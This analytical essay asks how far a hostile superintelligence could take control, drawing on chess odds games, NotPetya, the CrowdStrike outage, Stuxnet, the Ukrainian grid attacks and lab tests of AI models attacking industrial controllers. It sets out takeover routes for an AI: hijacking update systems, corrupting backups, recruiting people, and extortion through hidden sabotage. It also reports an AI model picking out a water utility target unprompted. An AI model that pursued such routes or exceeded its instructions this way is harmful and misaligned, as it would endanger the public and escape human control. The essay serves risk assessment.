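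Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), takes a position between these two. He rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world almost at once and the idea that it would add very little. He borrows a term from economics, the *marginal return* to something, which means how much a bit more of it helps. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains nothing from hiring another pilot. Amodei wants people to ask in the same way how much more intelligence would help with each task, and what else would be holding the task back. He lists five such limits:

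- **Slow experiments.** Cells, animals and machines run at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Where nobody has made the relevant measurements, a cleverer reader of the existing ones may not get further.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems, including chaotic ones, are too complicated for any mind to predict well.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, institutions and people's habits slow down even good ideas.
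- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, however clever its designer.

The first limit, the time experiments take, is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a project needs ten experiments, one after another. Each takes three months, and the scientists think for a month before each one, so the project takes forty months. An AI that does all the thinking instantly saves only a quarter of that time. But if it can learn the same things from three well-chosen experiments, the project takes nine months. So intelligence helps most by reducing the number of experiments, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's side of the argument. How far that number can fall is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs for software, chemistry and human disease.

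The list applies unevenly to an AI that wants power. One of the limits, human constraints, is partly a matter of choice, and a hostile AI could ignore laws and safety trials that an honest company would respect. Skipping trials would save time but add risk, because plausible designs often fail, and an AI's would too. The other four limits apply to it as much as to anyone. Amodei doesn't present the list as a reason to relax, since he also says that a large group of very smart people could drastically speed up progress on hundreds of problems.

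### "Intelligence is not magic"

Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and sceptics often say more bluntly that "intelligence is not magic". The essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* accepts this but replies that even humans do things that look impossible to other people. Trevor Rainbolt can identify a country from a photograph of its pavement. Stephen Wiltshire drew New York in detail after twenty minutes in a helicopter. The negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender over the phone, and Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison. The essay argues that if human brains can do this, a superintelligence will surprise us far more.

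Guzmán is the most relevant example, because he still had power outside while he was locked up. But readers of the essay pointed out that his brother ran the cartel while he was inside, and that associates brought him suitcases of cash to bribe the guards. He already had money and loyal followers when he entered prison, whereas a confined AI would have neither at first, though it might acquire both. Rainbolt's fans pointed out that his skill comes largely from deliberate practice, and that his best-known video shows only his best guesses.

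Another reader made a better argument for the essay's conclusion. A person with one of these abilities is merely remarkable, but an AI could have all of them at once and run as thousands of copies, which would make it a very different opponent from any single human. It is still hard to say how powerful it would be, because memorising a skyline and identifying pavements are not skills that help much in running a country. These examples are good evidence that a superintelligence would do things we didn't expect, but much weaker evidence that those things would put it in charge.

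### Chess with missing pieces

In the chess analogy for a takeover, both sides start equal, but people and an AI would not. Chess players can test an unequal start by playing at *odds*, where the stronger player begins without one of their pieces. Odds games measure how much material a given advantage in skill can replace.

The best evidence comes from versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, that volunteers have adapted for odds games on the website Lichess. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, has published many of the results. His forum post *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes the matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Other scores appear in his exchange with the programmer Uri Blass in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The rest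 come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means each player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds per move. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time | Leela's score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number 2 | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 | Blass |
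| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 | Kaufman |
| A knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Classical (slow) | 3.5–4.5 | Blass |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 | Leela Chess Zero |
| A rook | Players in Jerusalem, from strong amateurs to an international master | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 | Leela Chess Zero |
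| A queen, against an opponent missing a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |
| A queen | Players rated over 3000 on Lichess for one-minute games | 1 min | 363–83 | Blass |

These scores are surprising because an extra rook normally decides a game between masters, and for decades it seemed obvious that it would let a master beat the best computer in slow chess. As recently as 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, given an extra knight, comfortably won a match against the engine Komodo. He recalls in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he lost the first game after blundering the piece straight back. Kaufman has an obvious interest in making his engine look good, but the games are public, so anyone can check them. In Jerusalem the organisers also paid prizes for wins and draws, which gave the players a reason to try hard.

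The results depend heavily on how much time the human has. In three-minute games, Leela easily beat Caruana despite starting without a knight. Benjamin, a weaker player than Caruana, beat it in slow games with the same handicap, although Leela came out ahead in the remaining games after the organisers let it search 50 per cent more positions per move. For rook odds, Kaufman estimates that humans play about 600 rating points better against Leela in slow games than in three-minute ones. A player with a 600-point advantage would score about 97 per cent against the weaker player. The estimate is rough because it compares grandmasters in fast games with amateurs in slow ones, but it still suggests that a side with more material should slow the game down if it can.

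The Jerusalem games also show how Leela overcomes a missing rook. It avoids even trades and keeps the position complicated, which gives its opponent many chances to make mistakes. Kaufman explains that being down nine pieces to eight is much better than being down five to four. In the five games that humans won, they traded pieces until the extra rook decided the game. No human won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by a standard engine, and some lost with over 90. A material advantage therefore helps people who make occasional mistakes much less than it would help a machine.

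The odds an engine can give the strongest players are still limited, though. Kaufman estimates that a fair match in slow chess would be against an international master at rook odds and a strong grandmaster at knight odds. Several grandmasters failed the queen-for-knight challenge before Xiong won the prize. He had a losing record on his first day, and he credited his win to practice against the full queen-odds version. People got better at beating the engine by playing it repeatedly, which they could do because losing had no consequences.

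### From the board to the world

Chess overstates what intelligence could do elsewhere, partly because its rules are fixed, but also because both players see the whole board and the engine had practised for this exact situation. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, networks that volunteers trained for specific handicaps were much stronger than the ordinary engine with its settings adjusted. An AI planning a takeover couldn't rehearse it millions of times, and a simulation of human society meant to replace that practice would face the problem Kelly raised, that simulations leave things out.

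The humans also had to play alone. Kaufman's rules denied the prize to anyone suspected of using an engine, but people defending a country would use every computer they had. With an ordinary chess program and an extra rook, Xiong would almost certainly win every game. Leela also starts with about three-quarters of its army, by the usual count of piece values, even without its queen. But an AI with no money, followers or machines of its own would be closer to a player with only a king, who cannot checkmate anyone, however skilled.

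Chess understates the danger in other ways. Leela can't hide its moves, win over opposing pieces or add pieces to its own side. An AI in the world could try all of these, and if any of them worked, its handicap would shrink over time. It could also start before its opponents knew they were playing. Humans do better in slow games because they use the extra time to think, and they won't do that if they don't know a game has started.

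## When shared software fails: NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

How well people could resist a hostile AI depends partly on how long they can manage without their computers. Two large software failures give some idea of how long that is. In June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya wiped computers at companies around the world. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Both the NotPetya attack and the accidental CrowdStrike outage spread through software that many organisations shared.

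### From a tax program to the world's ports

Ukrainian businesses use an accounting program called M.E.Doc to file their taxes. In 2017 its maker, a small company in Kyiv, sent out updates that customers' computers installed automatically because they came from the real supplier. Hackers broke into the company's servers and used the updates to plant a backdoor on customers' machines. On 27 June they released the NotPetya malware through it. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied it.

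Once inside an organisation, NotPetya spread by itself in two ways. It exploited a Windows flaw on computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix Microsoft had released in March. It also collected passwords from each infected computer's memory and used them to log in to other machines, so one unpatched computer could give it access to hundreds of patched ones. It soon spread beyond Ukraine because multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the same networks as their headquarters.

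Infected machines displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but paying was useless because the attackers had no workable way to restore the data. The victims included the drug company Merck, the delivery company FedEx and Ukrainian hospitals. NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which suggests that the attackers had little control over where it spread.

### How Maersk recovered

The Danish company Maersk handled nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping. *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, Andy Greenberg's 2018 article in *Wired*, reports that NotPetya got into the company's worldwide network through a single computer, on which a finance manager in Odesa had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed.

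Maersk's ships could still sail because their own computers were unharmed. But 17 of its 76 port terminals lost the software staff used to locate containers, and lorries queued outside closed gates. Employees took bookings through WhatsApp and personal email accounts, and taped paper documents to containers.

To rebuild the network, engineers needed a copy of the records on Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that track who may log in and what each person may use. Maersk had about 150 of these servers around the world, and each one regularly copied its records to the others, so that any server could replace another if a disk broke. But NotPetya spread along the same connections and wiped nearly all of the servers.

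One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before NotPetya arrived. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data to the recovery team in England, and nobody on the Ghanaian staff had a British visa. So an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who carried it to London.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that cargo volume had meanwhile fallen by only 20 per cent. Snabe had an interest in making the recovery sound impressive, and Greenberg found that some employees kept rebuilding systems for close to two months. Still, if the cargo figure is roughly right, a company that had lost almost all its office computers could do about four-fifths of its normal business by improvising.

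The attack cost Maersk up to $300 million. Tom Bossert, then the White House's homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg a US government estimate that the total damage was more than $10 billion. That makes NotPetya one of the most expensive cyberattacks ever, but $10 billion is roughly what the world economy produced every hour in 2017.

### A 78-minute mistake

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect nearly everything that happens. But an error in the kernel crashes the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

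CrowdStrike often sends small files describing new methods of attack to its Falcon security software on customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a file with an instruction to check a twenty-first item of data, but Falcon supplied only twenty. Falcon tried to read the missing item from memory it was not supposed to access, and Windows crashed. When a computer restarted, it loaded Falcon again and usually crashed again.

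CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Computers that were switched off or disconnected during that time were unaffected. But most of the computers already crashing couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction, so a technician had to start each of these in a special recovery mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, the technician first had to type in a 48-digit key, and some organisations had stored those keys on servers that had also crashed.

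Repairing 8.5 million computers by hand at fifteen minutes each would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand years of full-time work for one person. In practice, some machines recovered after repeated restarts, and many technicians worked on the rest at the same time. By 25 July, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again.

Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres lost important systems. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software took so long to catch up. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of that. The estimate doesn't cover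 smaller firms or most companies outside the United States.

### Why less than 1 per cent was enough

Microsoft calculated that the faulty file affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. If the same number of computers had failed at random, most people would hardly have noticed. A hospital with 500 computers would have lost four or five, and its staff would have used others nearby.

CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, and an organisation that buys Falcon tends to install it on nearly everything. A hospital therefore either lost nothing or lost a large share of its computers at once, including the spares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server and its backup each have a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. Both would fail on one day in 10,000 if the failures were independent, but on one day in 100 if a single bad update caused them all. In the second case,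 the backup gives almost no protection against the fault most likely to matter.

Relying on a few suppliers still makes sense for each customer. A specialist company can usually spot attackers better than a hospital's own staff, so its customers probably suffer fewer small disasters. But they all risk the same large disaster on the same day. No customer can remove that risk by choosing its own software carefully, because a hospital that avoids CrowdStrike may still need a laboratory or an ambulance service that uses it.

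The fault's reach was also clearly limited. Computers running Apple's macOS or Linux didn't crash, nor did Windows machines with a competitor's security software. Few Chinese organisations used CrowdStrike, so China largely escaped. This fits Vishal Misra's point that the internet has no central switch. To reach nearly every computer, an attacker would have to break into many suppliers and keep the early break-ins secret while working on the later ones.

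### Two failures in November 2026

Two more failures occurred within about a day of each other in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that they were separate and that officials found no evidence that AI caused either.

On 12 November many Microsoft 365 customers lost access to their email. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) summarises Microsoft's preliminary explanation. A July update had introduced a defect into the gateway servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's services, but it caused no trouble until the load on those servers increased. Microsoft then moved traffic from its Teams chat service onto the same gateways while about 14 per cent of their capacity was out of service for another reason.

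With 14 per cent of the servers missing, each of the others had to carry about 16 per cent more traffic than usual. Moving traffic away from a broken server is normally a good safety measure, but here it spread the failure, because the servers that took on the extra traffic then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent had stopped responding. If total traffic had stayed the same, each remaining server would have faced at least five times its normal load.

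The defect was months old, so engineers couldn't fix it by undoing the latest change. They disconnected the servers in batches, corrected the software and restarted them. The main outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

The CrowdStrike outage had uneven effects. Some staff in Britain's National Health Service turned to paper records, and hospitals cancelled some operations. But Barik reports in *Microsoft global outage* that Teams calls and messages largely kept working, and that IndiGo and Air India kept flying despite trouble with email. The consulting firm Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion. According to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), the credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS put the insured losses at $300 million to $500 million.

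The same article cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at four large internet suppliers, including Microsoft and Amazon, between January and 10 November 2026. It had counted 62 since the start of 2020, including those 18, so the average before 2026 was about seven a year. The rise may be real, or the tracker may have missed more of the older outages.

The other failure halted air travel. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, pays the contractor L3Harris to operate the network that carries radar and radio signals to its controllers. On 13 November an L3Harris technician was replacing a copper connection with optical fibre at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Soon the network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A modern web server could easily handle that load, but it overwhelmed the FAA's older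 equipment.

Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA stopped departures across the country for four to five hours, the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports that cancellations passed 18,000 over three days and that the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers.

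Nearly 3,500 aircraft were already in the air when the stop began. Controllers and pilots landed them safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Meanwhile L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a second site in Amarillo, Texas, and technicians turned off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices.

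The people involved agree that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network, but they still dispute the cause. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, blames a bad installation. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), he testified that the technician didn't know the main fibre line had a fault and forced the change through when the new device wouldn't configure itself, which set off the flood on a backup copper line.

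Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, according to WPXI's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. L3Harris (2026) instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, told Burke that the device worked "exactly as it was configured and did not fail" (*L3Harris Technologies*, 2026).

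Bedford called his account preliminary. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate, and MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he and L3Harris also disagree about whether the company has shared the network's records. WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress* reports that technicians had installed the same kind of device on this network at least 68 times without trouble. Any of the explanations would fit that record, because past successes don't rule out a rare combination of faults.

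The backups failed here much as they had at Maersk, because the trouble reached both the primary and the backup lines. A similar failure in Dallas in September 2025 had stopped flights at two airports for about five hours. According to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*, an American Airlines executive said that two cut cables had affected both the main and the secondary data paths. The FAA faulted L3Harris for not making sure that the backups worked.

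### What an attacker could do with the same reach

None of these failures gave anyone control of a shipping company or an airline. The FAA's network became unreliable and people stopped using it, but nobody used it to redirect planes.

The NotPetya attackers came closest to taking control. Before 27 June, their backdoor let them run programs on M.E.Doc customers' computers, so they could have spied on those companies or altered their records. Wiping the machines caused far more damage, but the attackers could no longer use them.

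In 2020, another group of hackers hid a program in an update from SolarWinds, a Texan company whose software manages computer networks. About 18,000 customers installed the update. The American government, which blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, found that the hackers had used it to get into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, where they stayed unnoticed for months. They used their access to steal information rather than to run the agencies, but the case shows that a supplier's update can give an attacker lasting access if nothing visibly breaks.

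The CrowdStrike outage is a better model for an ambitious AI than NotPetya is. CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty update to millions of computers in 78 minutes, through a system designed to send them instructions. An AI that took over such a system could send its own instructions, and if it understood the software well, it might avoid crashing the computers. These cases support the idea that access to shared software can give an AI control of the computers that run it. The support is weaker for the idea that an AI could keep control after people noticed, because owners can disconnect their machines and reinstall the software from clean copies.

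A clever attacker would try to prevent recovery by going after the backups first, as ransomware criminals already do. But an attacker working through the network can't erase an unplugged disk, so it would have to corrupt the data before anyone copied it, or persuade someone to plug the disk in. Maersk had an offline copy in Ghana only by chance. The bigger problem may be that many organisations don't know whether their offline copies are good enough to rebuild from.

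The recoveries also happened while most other things still worked. Maersk's staff could buy new laptops in shops and talk to customers on WhatsApp, and the man with the hard drive could fly from Nigeria to London because the airline's computers were running.

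## From code to machinery: Stuxnet, the Ukrainian grid and the controllers attacked in 2026

Maersk could rebuild its network in ten days because NotPetya had wiped its computers without breaking them. An attack on machinery can cause physical damage that restoring from a backup can't repair. The attacker usually works through an *industrial controller*, a small computer that operates physical equipment such as pumps, breakers or centrifuges.

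A controller in a waterworks reads the level in a tank many times a second, compares it with the level the engineers have set, and turns a pump on or off as needed. Operators in the control room see only what the controllers send to their screens. An intruder who commands the controllers may be able to empty the tank while the screens show it full.

Sending that kind of command takes different knowledge from breaking into an office computer. An intruder in an office computer can open a file called "payroll" and guess what it contains. In a controller, the intruder may find only that output 12 is on, and that could be a chlorine pump or a corridor light. Many plants also have safety devices that contain no software, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. Disrupting a plant is much easier. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026)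 points out that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected commands that even a failed attack may interrupt them.

Physical damage can also take much longer to fix. In NBC Los Angeles' *‘Cyber-physical attacks' fueled by AI are a growing threat, experts say*, MIT engineering professor Stuart Madnick explains that a power plant restarts soon after an ordinary cyberattack, but a plant that has burned down stays shut for weeks or months because many of its parts are custom-made.

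### Stuxnet

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. In 2009 and 2010, a program called Stuxnet took control of the Siemens controllers at the enrichment plant in Natanz. It occasionally changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed readings recorded during normal operation. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges. Journalists have traced the program to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility.

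The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by September 2010, but the program did nothing to machinery unless it found the particular arrangement of equipment at Natanz. Its makers therefore had to know that arrangement in detail. Symantec found signs that they had started work by late 2005, and the *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested the program on centrifuges of the same type. The makers also had to get the program into a plant with no internet connection. The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence carried it in.

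Stuxnet controlled the centrifuges for months because nobody at Natanz knew about it. Once researchers identified it, Iran could remove it and replace the broken centrifuges. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing through 2010.

An older program, fast16, required similar expertise. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), its core dates from 2005, and the program corrupted the results of engineering simulations without touching any machinery. Some of its triggers responded only to calculations that matter in nuclear weapons. Engineers got wrong answers with no sign of a fault. A program like this could seriously harm people who trust simulations, but they would find the errors if they checked the results against experiments.

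### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, operators at an electricity company in western Ukraine watched a cursor move across a screen by itself and open circuit breakers. Hackers had got into the company's network months earlier through infected email attachments. That afternoon they cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies. (A customer is usually a whole household or business, though some accounts say 225,000 people.) *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) calls this the first documented attack on industrial systems to cause a large-scale blackout.

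The hackers controlled the breakers only until crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand. Everyone had electricity again within about six hours. The hackers had also ruined the devices that connected the control rooms to the substations, so the companies ran parts of the network by hand for months afterwards. They could do this because they still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them. A more modern grid with fewer technicians might have taken longer to recover.

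Almost exactly a year later, hackers attacked a single large substation north of Kyiv. This time a program opened the breakers automatically. The city lost about a fifth of its power, and engineers restored it in a little over an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also wanted to damage the grid's equipment. They had tried to disable protective relays, which trip a breaker when the current becomes dangerous. If engineers had rushed to restore the power without that protection, they might have damaged the equipment themselves. The attempt to disable the relays failed because of a mistake in the code.

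In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both blackouts and NotPetya. From October 2022, Russian missile and drone attacks on the Ukrainian grid cut off power to millions of people at a time. Russia's hackers had years of experience with that grid by then, so the switch to missiles suggests that hacking alone could not cause outages on that scale, although a country already at war also had less reason to be subtle.

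### The controllers attacked in 2026

The attacks of 2026 needed much less preparation than Stuxnet because many owners had connected their equipment to the internet. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* cites a count of about 19.6 million exposed industrial devices and services in 2024. Many of these are remote-access portals or heating systems in office buildings, so the count is a poor measure of how many power stations a stranger could reach.

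In April, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and other American agencies issued a warning titled *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. In July, attackers hit the industrial equipment of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. By October, attacks had disrupted water utilities in at least seven states, with lost pressure and some flooding, and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026).

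These attacks did limited damage. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that some towns told people to boil their water as a precaution. It also cites *The Telegraph*, which blamed the British shutdown on Iran-backed hackers and reported that it did not affect the country's wider power supply.

AI's role in these attacks is easy to overstate, since nobody has publicly attributed any of the physical damage at the water utilities or the British plant to it. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published in August by the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers. (A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is the most common kind of industrial controller.) The agencies listed damaged equipment and injured workers among the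 possible consequences, but judged that the attackers were probably still exploring their targets and preparing for later attacks. The scripts relied on weaknesses that were already public.

AI seems to save attackers a lot of study. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once might have had to buy a controller or pore over its manuals before attacking it. In Mexico, an intruder used commercial AI models while breaking into several government organisations, including a water utility in Monterrey. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Anthropic's Claude identified a system connected to the utility's machinery as an important target without being told to look for one. The attempt to get into that system failed.

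The hardest part of an attack is often knowing how to break the machinery. An intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed the refrigeration compressors by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Someone involved evidently understood refrigeration. The makers of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, finished the part that copied it onto USB drives. But Help Net Security reports that they never finished the part meant to operate the equipment, and that an error made the malware delete itself before it could do anything.

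### AI models against industrial systems

Tests of AI models on such systems have produced very different results within one year. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. The newest models, released up to February 2026, completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and no attempt got past three. By May, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News*, AISI had reportedly seen Claude Mythos become the first leading model to complete a simulated industrial attack.

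The consulting firm Booz Allen went further and used real equipment. Its Virginia laboratory contains a mock factory with hundreds of devices, including working controllers and a robotic arm. The testers told the models which parts of the network to examine but gave them no engineering documents. The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control systems in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model took command of the arm and moved it, after a person had approved the physical step.

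One server in the factory already had open connections to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller that the model had found. The model wrote that it could send commands to the controllers and show false information on the operators' screens, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. But these models mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary functions, and Help Net Security concludes that a skilled engineer could have done the same more slowly. Booz Allen sells security services, so it benefits when such tests alarm people. Its results also concern how quickly a model can take control, and a factory's engineers would still have had the arm's emergency stop.

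In October, the security company Frenos published a larger study of planning. It tested six leading models and four *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download and run. Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that the researchers gave each model information about a target, the access an attacker already had, the possible actions and an objective. The model had to arrange the actions into a plan, which the researchers tested in a simulator.

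Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks down the 16,980 tests into 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. The rates of success for complete plans were:

| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three best leading models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other leading models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
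| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders cannot tell why the leading ones fell into two groups so far apart. The models sometimes skipped necessary steps or assumed access they didn't have. The researchers had also found the target and got in for them, so a 90 per cent rate for plans does not mean nine out of ten real attacks would succeed. But Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and better tools might have raised their scores.

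### What a cleverer attacker could skip

A superintelligence could probably avoid much of the expense of Stuxnet. It could find the flaws and write the code itself, and it would know what is in the textbooks on refrigeration or centrifuges. A better programmer would presumably also have avoided the mistake that saved the relays near Kyiv.

A superintelligence would still need to know the particular plant. It could read accurate engineering drawings if they were stored on a computer it had broken into. But if a technician had swapped two wires without recording it, the AI would have to discover the change from how the plant behaves, and experiments on a running plant can set off alarms. Code alone also can't cross a physical gap in a network. Somebody has to carry it across or connect the two sides, so the AI would have to deceive or recruit a person, as the makers of Stuxnet reportedly did.

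Intelligence helps least with keeping control once people have discovered the takeover. An engineer can unplug a controller and turn a valve by hand, if the owners have kept manual controls and staff who know how to use them. Stuxnet held its controllers for months by staying secret, but a ruler can't stay secret because it has to give people orders.

A threat might solve this problem for the AI. Suppose it had hidden sabotage in thousands of controllers, then announced this and made demands. Engineers could check the controllers one at a time, but for months they wouldn't know whether they had found everything, and meanwhile the AI could carry out its threat. During those months, the AI would dominate the country in the republican sense. Governments already worry about a milder version. In 2024 the head of the FBI told Congress that Chinese hackers had got into American infrastructure so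 that they could damage it, NBC Los Angeles reports. The AI's threat would weaken with every controller that engineers cleaned, so the AI would have to use that time to gain more lasting power.

### A hundred million people without power

Electricity is the obvious target for such a threat, because nearly everything else depends on it. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimates that a hacker would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. The paper describes this as roughly 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far.

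The comparison with past attacks holds up. The imagined blackout, with a hundred million people losing power for 168 hours, comes to 16.8 billion person-hours. The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 cut off 225,000 customers for at most six hours, or 1.35 million customer-hours. The imagined blackout is about 12,000 times larger if each customer is counted as one person, and around 5,000 times larger if each is counted as two or three.

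GovAI's estimate of the cost is easier to question. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's published a scenario in which hackers damage generators in the north-eastern United States. Fortune (2015) reported that the estimated loss was $243 billion for a blackout of about four days. An accidental blackout in the same region in August 2003 provides a check. The table does not adjust for inflation, and it assumes that the Americans affected in 2003 were without power for an average of one day.

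| Blackout | People | Length | Cost | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 7 days | $100 billion | $143 |
| Lloyd's scenario | 93 million | 4 days | $243 billion | $653 |
| United States, 2003 | 40 million | 1 day | $4–10 billion | $100–250 |

At Lloyd's rate, cutting off 22 million people for a week would cause $100 billion of damage. But that rate is more than four times what the average American produced in a day in 2015, so it makes sense only if large losses continue after the power returns. Adjusted for inflation, the 2003 blackout cost roughly $180 to $450 per person per day. GovAI's blackout may therefore be two or three times larger than it needs to be, although longer blackouts may cost more or less per day than short ones. Even if it were five times too large, the attack would still be at least a thousand times larger than Ukraine's.

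GovAI finds no single technical obstacle to an attack on this scale, and thinks the main limit is the capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. This is a good reason to doubt that a criminal gang with a chatbot could do it, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence could, since an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself would have enough skilled workers. It might also reach many targets through one supplier, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did. The attack could also succeed despite some failures. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in the Lloyd's scenario only 10 per cent of the targeted generators had to go down.

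Secrecy is harder to maintain across so many targets. Suppose an attacker must hide in 100 companies until the chosen day, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of noticing. The chance that none of them notices is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. One discovery need not ruin the plan, but the company would probably warn the others. Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security firm Mandiant, doubts that a human attacker would try to hit so many targets. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), he expects a major attack on a few targets or one industry, because using the best weapons on everything would be wasteful. An AI attempting a takeover might attack everything anyway, since it couldn't expect a second chance.

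GovAI also argues that the strongest states may already be able to carry out such an attack but refrain because they fear retaliation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes this restraint in its model of an attack on a large American grid company. The modelled attacker wants to do billions of dollars of damage without provoking certain retaliation, and the attack cuts power to about one million customers. A hostile AI would have a different reason to hesitate, because the blackout would also hit its data centres.

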